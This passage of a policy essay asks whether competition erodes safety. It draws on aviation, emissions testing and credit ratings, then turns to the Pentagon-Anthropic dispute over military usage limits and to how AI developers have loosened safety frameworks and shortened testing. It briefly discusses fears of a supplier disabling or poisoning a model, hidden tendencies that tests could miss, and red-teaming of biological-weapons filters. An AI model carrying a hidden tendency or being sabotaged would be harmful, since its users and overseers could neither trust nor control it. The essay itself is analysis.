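In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), a paper for the University of California, Berkeley, Will Hunt looked for a race to the bottom over AI in aviation. From interviews with aviation experts, he found little sign of one and some sign of a long, slow race to the top. The industry was using machine learning for jobs such as predicting when parts would need maintenance, but was very cautious about letting it control aircraft. Under certification rules, engineers are expected to trace how software meets each of its requirements, which is difficult with a neural network. Hunt's findings only partly support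 the view that markets reward safety, because interviews cannot show how much of the caution came from customers and how much from regulators, who could stop an unproven system from flying.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how these protections can fail. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in a final report by its Democratic majority, found that "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with Airbus's A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model, so it had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor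 change. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

Competition was one of several causes. The committee also blamed the FAA, which had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees. Indonesian investigators found that maintenance errors and the crew's response contributed to the first crash.

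The airlines that bought the 737 MAX were expert, repeat customers, but they could not see the fault. They also could not easily switch manufacturers, because there were only two large ones and waiting lists ran to several years. They and Boeing's other customers still imposed a heavy cost. By January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion, and Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing in every year from 2019 to 2025. A firm that weighed its future profits as Klein and Leffler describe would have paid for the simulator training, but the prospect of a loss deters only managers who recognise the risk. The loss also did not quickly restore quality. In January 2024, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, and the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and oversee its factory workers adequately.

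### When the customer wants leniency

New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions at a fixed price. The owner of a polluting car wants it to pass, and other people breathe most of the exhaust. A garage cannot attract customers by charging less for the test, but it can pass their cars and hope the owners return for repairs.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. They counted each facility's competitors within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. After allowing for the car's age, mileage and model, they found that each extra competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Because only about 7% of cars failed, that means slightly more than one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. They estimate that local competition produced at least 39,000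 extra passes over the four years.

Bennett and colleagues also checked whether areas with many testing facilities might have higher pass rates for some reason other than competition. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when they had neighbours, presumably because they had no customers to lose. The effect appeared in cars from before the 2001 model year, whose tests were easier to manipulate, and almost disappeared in newer ones. Facilities in their first year of business responded to competitors about four times as strongly as established ones. The researchers still warn that their results do not prove causation, because the number of competitors in an area is not random. The effect is also small compared with the fraud that happens anyway. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages pass 20 to 50% of the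 cars that should fail.

Manufacturers can cheat on emissions too. Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that detected laboratory tests and changed how the car behaved. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes models of the car industry, based partly on actual emissions, in which fierce competition led to more cheating.

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, explains why decent owners behave unethically in such markets. He assumes that they value ethical conduct but, as with most goods, buy less of it when they have less money. If rivals cut costs by employing children or bribing tax officials, prices fall and so does the honest owner's income. The owner is then less willing to pay for good conduct, even though nobody has become greedier. Bribes that reduce a firm's taxes spread especially easily because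 the firm and the official both gain and neither has a reason to report the other, as with a driver and a lenient garage.

The argument that refusing a contract only hands it to a rival is a form of what *Incentives and Ethics* calls the "replacement excuse". The paper cites theoretical work showing that, under certain conditions, a perfectly competitive market produces the same outcome whether suppliers care about others or are entirely selfish.

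Shleifer expects moral pressure to work better on more profitable firms. Campaigners can influence Nike more easily than a subcontractor struggling to survive, because Nike earns extra profit from its brand. He doubts that consumers will reward an honest firm soon enough to save it. But he is optimistic about competition in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and richer societies are more willing to pay for ethical conduct and to enforce laws against misconduct. Even if he is right, those benefits could take decades. He argues from examples, which also include executive pay and earnings manipulation, and doesn't measure any of these effects.

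Credit rating is another service whose paying customers may prefer a generous verdict to an accurate one. A company that issues a bond pays an agency to rate it, investors rely on the rating, and a mistake may go unnoticed for years. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

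*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which the rating agency Fitch grew at different rates. Where Fitch's share was higher, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to bond yields and worse at predicting defaults. In one calculation, where Fitch's share was low, firms with a speculative ("junk") rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with an investment-grade rating. Where its share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Becker and Milbourn concluded that competition had probably reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting, as Klein and Leffler's theory would suggest.

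In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute part of this result. They accounted for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. If they are right, Fitch may have grown in industries that already had higher ratings for other reasons. For ratings of governments, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* found that pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win market share.

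Becker and Milbourn themselves point to stock analysis as a market where competition had positive effects. Analysts also sell opinions, but they earn their money indirectly from the investors who use their recommendations, and they make short-term predictions that investors can soon check.

### Business customers and armed forces

The number of competitors poorly predicts what happens to quality. The table compares the markets by who pays, who is harmed and how soon anyone discovers the harm.

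| Market | Who pays | Who bears most of the harm | When failures show | Evidence on competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Passengers | Passengers and crew | At once | No rise in accident risk after deregulation |
| Aircraft manufacture | Airlines | Passengers and crew, then airlines | Often after years | Pressure to match Airbus contributed to the 737 MAX's faults |
| Emissions tests | Car owners | People exposed to the fumes | Seldom | More competitors went with more lenient tests |
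| Bond ratings | Bond issuers | Investors | After years | Ratings became less accurate, though economists dispute the inflation |
| Stock analysis | Investors, indirectly | Investors | Soon | Positive effects |

Competition did the least damage where customers themselves were harmed and soon found out about it, and more where they wanted leniency or could not see the fault. Airlines also had a regulator that could ground them, and none of these studies separates the regulator's effect from the passengers'.

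Businesses that buy AI models resemble airline passengers in some respects. They use a model every day, notice many of its mistakes and can often change supplier quickly. They can also be held liable for losses that a model's mistakes cause other people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Rulings like this give businesses a reason to demand accuracy from their suppliers. Developers should therefore face commercial pressure to reduce their models' errors in coding, legal research and customer service, and a race to the top is most plausible for this kind of reliability.

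That pressure is much weaker for the dangers that safety frameworks cover. A law firm loses nothing directly if a stranger uses the same model to help make a pathogen, and it cannot tell from its own work whether the developer tested for this. But it does notice when a safety filter refuses a harmless question, so a more permissive model is the better product for it, much as a garage with lenient emissions tests is more useful to the owner of a polluting car. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that AI developers have replaced traditional safety methods and terms with ill-defined ones. If so, even a customer who cares about these dangers will find it hard to compare suppliers.

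Frontier developers do have more to lose than a New York garage. They are few and well known, closer to Nike than to its subcontractors, so public criticism may influence them. Much of their value also depends on profits they have yet to earn. A catastrophe could destroy those profits, but, as at Boeing, this will make a company careful only if its managers think a catastrophe could happen.

An armed force suffers directly if its weapons jam, miss or hit its own troops, so it has good reason to care about these failures. A buyer as large as the Pentagon can also demand trials before it pays. But unless a war is already under way, it may not learn how a weapon performs in battle until years after the purchase. By then the supplier may have sold thousands of units and moved on to the next model.

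The buyer's interest is less direct when a targeting system mistakes a civilian for a soldier. The victims are often foreigners who did not choose the supplier and cannot vote out the government that did. That government may still lose allies or face investigations, and its commanders have legal duties to protect civilians. These pressures give a military some reason to want accurate targeting, but they depend on somebody discovering the error and being able to hold the government accountable.

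The market case for limits on use is even weaker, because buyers can penalise a company for those limits even while rewarding it for reliability. If an agency wants to analyse data on its own citizens, a supplier that forbids domestic surveillance offers it less than one that doesn't, however well both systems work.

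## The case that governments, not suppliers, should set the limits

A buyer may be right to turn away a supplier that limits how its products are used. The Pentagon's leaders and the heads of some defence technology firms think so, because they want elected governments to set those limits. On this view, a developer that drops its own limits on military use has deferred to an accountable government, and its ethics have not eroded.

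The fullest statements of this view came out of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over its limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that bars a supplier's product from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on them.

### An elected government and its suppliers

Hegseth announced the designation in a post that accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives" (reproduced in US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Three days earlier, he had told Dario Amodei that no company could object to individual uses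 of its product, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, says that Congress passes laws, agencies turn them into regulations, and everyone else complies. He argues that a company that adds rules "above and beyond what Congress has passed" is making public policy without a mandate, which "is not democratic." Semafor reported that the military sees a model as it sees any other weapon it buys and wants to decide for itself how to use it.

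In an interview covered in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026), Luckey, the founder of Anduril, said that decisions about military technology must stay "in the hands of the people", and that anyone who wants defence companies to go beyond the law wants a "corporatocracy". He takes the principle further than others by also letting the government tell him which customers he may sell to. He argued that if Google's 2018 withdrawal from Project Maven, after protests by its staff, had become the norm, technology executives would have had more power over foreign policy than the president.

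Luckey sells weapons to the Pentagon, so he has an interest in pleasing it. But Gruber (2026), a technology commentator, also saw the dispute as a question of whether elected leaders or chief executives set defence policy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has accepted for his own company much of the principle that governments should set the limits. He told his employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions," according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026).

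### Emergencies, control and China

Michael's second argument is that nobody can write the exceptions in advance. He said that in negotiations he would raise a scenario, such as a drone swarm attack, and Anthropic would offer an exception for it. SecurityWeek quoted him as saying he "can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for. He told Pirate Wires that he could not know every exception for a department of three million people. He does want safeguards, but ones designed for military work.

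This is a good argument against a rigid ban on autonomous weapons, because a base under attack may have to fire faster than a person can react. It is much weaker when applied to surveillance of Americans, because an agency usually has time to ask a judge.

Michael also feared losing control of the system. In the memo that justified the designation, he warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" its model or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He said on a podcast that a rogue developer might "poison the model", according to Fortune (2026). The district court found little support for the fear that Anthropic would interfere. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model after delivery. To update Claude, the company must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before use.

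The government then relied on a subtler risk, that Anthropic might build its "moral and policy judgments" into a model before delivery. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that, at a hearing on the designation, appeals judge Gregory Katsas observed that the Pentagon would soon need newer models and that AI would be "totally different" in three months. Tests before delivery could miss a hidden tendency in any supplier's model, however, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other opaque models. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms partly because they removed the risk of a shutdown mid-operation. But OpenAI says it supplies its models only through the cloud and keeps control of access and monitoring, which seems to give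 it more technical power to interrupt a mission than Anthropic had.

Michael also testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. No commander under attack could work that way. But the limit was only contractual, so the system would still have worked for a commander who did not wait, and the risk would have been a dispute with the supplier.

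Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, told Mathews (2026, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense' AI products*) that he would favour "very heavy" legal constraints if he knew that China, Russia and Iran would not build such systems. Because he is sure they will, he wants the Pentagon to have "wide license". Palantir has also argued that Silicon Valley owes the United States "a moral debt" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*).

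Karp's argument depends on the United States having rivals, unlike Luckey's. Karp describes a collective action problem, so anyone who accepts his reasoning accepts that rivalry erodes limits on military AI and believes the United States is right to let it.

Anthropic does not dispute the duty to defend democracies. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called using AI for this purpose existentially important and wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Rivalry with China is therefore a better reason for a developer to sell to the Pentagon, which Anthropic already did, than to drop a limit on surveillance of Americans.

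Karp disagrees with Luckey about domestic use. He told Mathews that technology companies should form a consortium and impose limits on what American agencies do with AI inside the country, even though those agencies answer to the same elected president. He also said that the Pentagon had no plans for domestic use. That claim is hard to reconcile with Michael's complaint, in SecurityWeek, that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people".

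### How much the law settles

The democratic argument is most persuasive where elected representatives have already decided what the military may do. Michael could cite statutes on surveillance, but for autonomous weapons he cited regulations that the Pentagon had issued itself. DefenseScoop (2026) pointed out that Congress has set no limits on those weapons. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, warned on a Lawfare podcast that a supplier relying on such rules is protected only until the Pentagon changes them.

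The statutes also have gaps. Amodei's main example is that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. An analyst could once do little with millions of scattered records, but a model can assemble them into a picture of any person's life. Buying the records is still legal, but it now threatens privacy far more, and Congress has not yet had to decide whether that is acceptable.

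Under an "any lawful use" term, the buyer interprets the law. Tillipman explains that a contractor who thinks a use is illegal must typically keep working and seek a remedy later, usually money, and that a ruling may come months or years after the event. That process does not cover some AI contracts, which the Pentagon signs under a flexible procedure that gives the supplier only the remedies it negotiated. The Constitution and surveillance statutes bind the government regardless of the contract, but they protect better against abuses that become known than against those on classified networks, where neither voters nor the supplier can see what the model is doing.

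Developers have no right to run military operations. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose other contractors, but he argues that a seller may refuse a sale. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026) agrees with both sides up to this point. In his view, Lockheed Martin should not choose the missions for an F-35 it has sold to the military. The government also should not force a company to do work it finds objectionable, so Anthropic can keep its limits and lose the contract.

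People who agree that governments should set the limits can still disagree about punishing a company that refuses. Luckey said he would have been even more forceful than Hegseth, in Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). More than 30 former defence officials and technology policy leaders told Congress that the designation power existed to keep out foreign adversaries, according to Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach*. The courts have so far divided on the question. Karp predicted in Fortune (2026) that companies which fail the military will cause their technology to be nationalised. This may be a sound warning about power, but it gives no reason to think the government's limits are better. Wiblin usefully separates the two charges against Anthropic, that it was naive to resist the state and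 that it was undemocratic to do so.

### Leaving it to Congress

A writer in Lawfare argued that if Michael's objection is that companies should not go beyond what Congress has passed, the obvious remedy is for Congress to pass more laws. Rozenshtein writes that Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions, require or forbid certain features in those systems, and make the Pentagon report how it uses them.

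He gives two reasons for preferring legislation to a supplier's conscience. The first is that a supplier cannot maintain a limit alone. The second is that rules based on the values of whoever runs a company will sometimes reflect values one dislikes. He asks people who sided with Anthropic because they distrusted the Trump administration to imagine that a different president takes office in 2029 and xAI refuses to let its models support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Many of Anthropic's defenders would then want the government to prevail, or at least to be free to drop the supplier.

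The weakness of this view is that, until Congress acts, the Pentagon or its suppliers will in practice set the limits. Experts at the University of Oxford (2026) observed that companies' usage policies were filling, poorly, gaps in governance that predated the present administration. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for safeguards in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027.

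### "Wrong" and "not ready"

A supplier can refuse a use because it believes the use is wrong or that its model is not reliable enough. Anthropic gave both reasons for both of its limits, in Amodei's public statements and in his emails to Michael.

| Use | The use is wrong | The model is not reliable enough |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance of Americans | It is incompatible with democratic values | It may collect more about Americans than the user intended |
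| Fully autonomous weapons | An army of drones could fight without human soldiers deciding whom to shoot | It is too unpredictable to select targets |

One can tell the grounds apart by asking whether a perfect model would remove the objection. It mostly would not for surveillance, because a model that made no mistakes would be a more powerful tool for watching people. It would remove much of the objection to autonomous weapons. Amodei offered to work with the Pentagon on making such weapons more reliable, which suggests he did not think them wrong in principle. But a perfectly reliable weapon would also carry out illegal orders, and Amodei told WBUR (2026) that there was "an oversight question too". Salon (2026) quotes a sharper version of this concern, that constitutional protections depend on people who would, one hopes, disobey such orders.

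The government's case is stronger against limits that suppliers set on moral grounds than against those based on reliability. A developer's engineers know no more than other citizens about how much surveillance a free country should tolerate, and nobody elected them to decide. They may decline to take part, but they have a poor claim to settle the matter for everyone. Reliability is partly a question of fact, and a government's electoral mandate does not change a model's error rate. When Amodei wrote to Michael about his model's "edge cases, and failure modes", he was describing a system his company had trained and tested. Stating such limits does not decide how the government uses the model, just as an aircraft maker does not choose missions by stating the load at which a wing may fail.

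The judges who doubted Anthropic's case unintentionally strengthened this point. Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and his colleague Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They meant that the Pentagon had reason to be wary of the supplier. But a model too opaque to trust is also poorly suited to choosing targets without supervision, whichever company made it.

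The Pentagon can still reply that although the supplier may know a model's error rate best, whether that rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. If a model mistakes a harmless object for a threat twice in every hundred sightings, a commander defending a remote base against drones might accept that rate, while one planning strikes in a crowded city should not. One speaker in The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* questioned the punishment of the company but agreed that the Pentagon should decide when autonomous weapons are ready. The supplier's knowledge is also incomplete, since the Pentagon runs its own evaluations and Anthropic cannot see the prompts that military users type.

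So the supplier has a strong claim to report how its model fails and to refuse to vouch for it, but a weaker claim to decide what risk a commander may take. Companies also have a motive to present moral objections as technical ones, because technical objections are harder to dismiss. Anthropic told the Pentagon that its proposals came from knowledge of its models, but it also said that dropping them would "contradict our deeply held values". Both can be true, and published test results would help outsiders judge how much weight to give the technical reasons.

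### Which evidence still counts

Google, Meta and OpenAI lifted their bans on military use, but people who hold the government's view see this as weak evidence that commitments erode. They think the decision was never the companies' to make. If the companies acted to avoid losing sales, a commitment still eroded, but on this view the public lost nothing of value. It is also hard to tell whether a company is deferring to the government or protecting its sales. Altman told staff that they did not make operational decisions, and in the same meeting he predicted that a rival, probably xAI, would offer to do "whatever you want".

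Weakened testing would undermine the government's position. Michael answered Anthropic that the Pentagon and other agencies already have their own restrictions and safety tests, so a supplier's limits add nothing useful. That answer relies on the tests, so it would fail if the Pentagon cut them to save time. Hegseth's order to remove "blockers" from test and evaluation is therefore more troubling for this position than any change to a usage policy. The same is true when a developer withdraws a warning about reliability without improving the model, or tells its military customer less about how the model fails.

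The argument also does not excuse a developer that weakens its safety framework. A government's authority over its armed forces has no bearing on whether a company tests a public chatbot before release to see if it can help users with biological weapons.

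## Have AI developers weakened their safety frameworks under competition?

Anthropic removed the most important promise in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It gave competition as one of its reasons. The company had described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. This implied that it would pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe.

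Other developers have made smaller changes to their frameworks, and several have released models after short tests or without a timely safety report. But in the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training for safety reasons, which delayed them relative to their rivals.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose, writing that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

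Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. Tests had shown less clearly than it expected when a model crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. The company had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but it found that they cared more about competitiveness and growth. It also expected to need some safeguards that no single company could provide alone. RAND, a research organisation that ranks the security of AI models on a five-level scale, considers the top level "currently not possible".

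The table compares Anthropic's earlier policy, as described in Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, with the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of a dangerous model "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" | Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing", and promises a delay only in two situations that depend on its rivals |
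| Theft of a model by a hostile state | Anthropic commits itself to protection at about RAND's fourth level | The fourth level is a recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | A model that can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" obliges Anthropic to write a case that it has reduced the risk | The threshold is much higher, and a "strong argument" for safety is a recommendation to the industry |
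| Help with chemical and biological weapons | Filters, access controls and protection against theft | Anthropic "will maintain or improve on" the same protections |

Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, initially disliked the new version of Anthropic's safety framework but came to view it more favourably. They point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future, more dangerous models.

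The old promise also had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. The weakening therefore arguably began in 2024, though few people noticed. The exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic left the change out of its published list of that version's most notable revisions.

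The exception makes the 2026 rewrite less of a break from the earlier policy, but the default still changed. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and needed a reason to lower them. It now starts with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them only if its competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. As a result, uncertainty about what rivals are doing now favours carrying on, whereas it used to favour caution.

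On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required Anthropic to write a case for the model's safety. Two weeks later the company removed both the threshold and the requirement. In May 2025 Anthropic had also weakened its next security standard eight days before first applying it to a model, by no longer requiring it to stop theft by sophisticated insiders.

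Competition is not the only explanation for this pattern. Engineers often discover that a requirement is badly drafted when they are about to implement it. Anthropic defended the insider exemption by arguing that the main danger at that level came from many people misusing an unguarded model, and that an employee's theft would do little to increase that danger. In the case of sabotage risk, the company gave up an obligation but kept doing much of the work, and it had published a report on Opus 4.6 even though it believed the model was below the threshold.

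Withdrawing the promise to pause still meets the definition of erosion on Anthropic's own account, since the company said that keeping it could mean falling behind. Williams and Freund defend the decision. They argue that Anthropic would have lost its place at the frontier if it had honoured the promise, and that keeping the promise but using the exception would have tempted it to understate how much danger its models added. They consider dropping the promise and explaining why the most honest course. They never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If they were right, the public lost less protection in 2026 than the change in wording suggests, because it had less to begin with. But many people had taken the promise at face value, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct them.

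### What replaced it

Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models every three to six months and explains why it decided to go ahead. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic does not treat as binding. Both give outsiders new information, especially about models the company uses internally but has not released.

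Anthropic has so far kept to the new procedures. It published a *Risk Report* in August 2026, six months after the first. One of its Roadmap goals was to build an in-house method of finding ways around its biological-weapons filters that worked at least as well as paying hundreds of outsiders to do the same. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. However, Anthropic sets these goals and judges for itself whether it has met them, and the policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances.

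An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the promise to pause. It mostly concerns "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and it covers three situations:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lapses if it loses its lead.
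- If every rival with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.
- If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay. This applies to models of any ability.

The list omits the case in which several developers are nearly level and at least one is careless. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, the leader cuts its precautions most when the contest is close. Anthropic made clear in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause in that case, but it has not promised to.

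Anthropic has amended its safety policy four times since February, with some changes loosening it and others tightening it. In May it rewrote the threshold for new biological weapons. A model now has to be able to substitute for rare experts, rather than just give significant help to a capable team, so the required ability is higher. But the weapon now only has to be capable of causing a disaster comparable to Covid-19, whereas the earlier threshold was damage "far beyond" that.

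In July Anthropic decided that AI would not count as dramatically accelerating research if the overall pace of progress stayed constant, even if it would have slowed sharply without AI's help. This raises the threshold on which the appendix's promises to delay depend. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it has struggled to define. The company also stopped giving the fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and now guarantees them to at least 200 employees. The July text was still the latest version on Anthropic's website on 2 December 2026.

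### Competitor clauses elsewhere

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, to ensure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind had set looser conditions two months earlier, writing in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's safeguards might depend on whether other AI developers "adopt similar protocols".

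| Developer and date | What it may do if rivals are less careful | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency | A rival threatens imminent catastrophe, and AI would help to prevent it |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Lower its safeguards to reflect a rival's | Anthropic presses the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Decline to adopt some safeguards | None specified |
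| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjust its requirements | It announces the change, does not meaningfully raise overall risk and remains safer than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Proceed without the safeguards it recommends to the industry | If comparison with rivals is a major part of the case, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve |

Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, contains a less obvious version of this. Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta could not reduce the risk. A model is less likely to uniquely enable an attack if a competitor already sells one that offers the same help.

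xAI moved more slowly than the others. Its draft of February 2025 applied only to unspecified future models. The company promised a final version within three months, missed that deadline and published one in August.

Under these clauses, one careless developer could release all the others from their promises. OpenAI's condition that it will stay safer than the rival limits how far its standards could fall, but that limit would depend largely on how careless the rival was. OpenAI would also have to judge for itself whether relaxing its standards added to the risk, when it had a commercial reason to conclude that it did not.

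Conditional promises can also support restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that promised to be careful whatever its rival did would give that rival no reason to be careful too. Anthropic's appendix follows this logic where it commits the company to match careful competitors. That commitment depends on developers showing one another credible evidence of their safeguards, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

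A developer that writes such a clause shows that it expects pressure from competitors, but has not necessarily given in to it. Outsiders can learn little from the clause about how the developer treats a model that is about to go on sale.

OpenAI made other changes to its framework in April 2025 that had less to do with rivals. It stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and said it would handle the problem through its other policies. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at the company, pointed out that it had also dropped a requirement to test versions of a model given extra training for particular tasks. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The two companies were studying much the same technology and competing for the same customers, so neither new knowledge nor competition easily explains why they moved in opposite directions.

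### Shorter tests and late reports

OpenAI spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. The Washington Post reported that in May 2024 the company squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week, and that employees complained it had planned the launch party before knowing the results. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups were getting only days to test some new models. METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with simple tools.

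Eight people familiar with OpenAI's safety tests told the Financial Times that the tests had become less thorough as the company hurried to keep its competitive edge. This is some of the most direct evidence that competition affected a developer's conduct. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can shorten a test without weakening it, but only for dangers that the designers already know to look for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. A shorter test is most likely to miss dangers of this kind.

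Developers have also published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published the first document on its safety about three weeks later. OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety report in August. When a report came late, customers and critics could not check the test results until many people were already using the model. The delay does not prove that the tests themselves were late or poor.

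In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including outside testing, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reporting what their models can do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, wrote a detailed scoring guide for each commitment and applied it to 16 companies' public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

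These figures are evidence of weak accountability, but they are poor evidence that safety commitments have eroded. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose its methods would get the same zero as one that leaves its weights exposed. The study also gives each company one score, so it cannot show whether practice improved or declined after 2023. A high disclosure score may not reflect careful testing, since OpenAI ranked first in the same year that its testers complained about a lack of time.

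The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades developers, allows comparison over time. In December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers received some form of D. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a permanent loss of control. The institute campaigns for stricter controls on AI, and its panel applies a demanding standard. But the grades of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had risen slightly since July, so on this measure two of the fiercest competitors became a little safer during 2025, or at least more open. The institute revises its criteria between editions, which makes small changes hard to interpret.

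### The pauses of 2026

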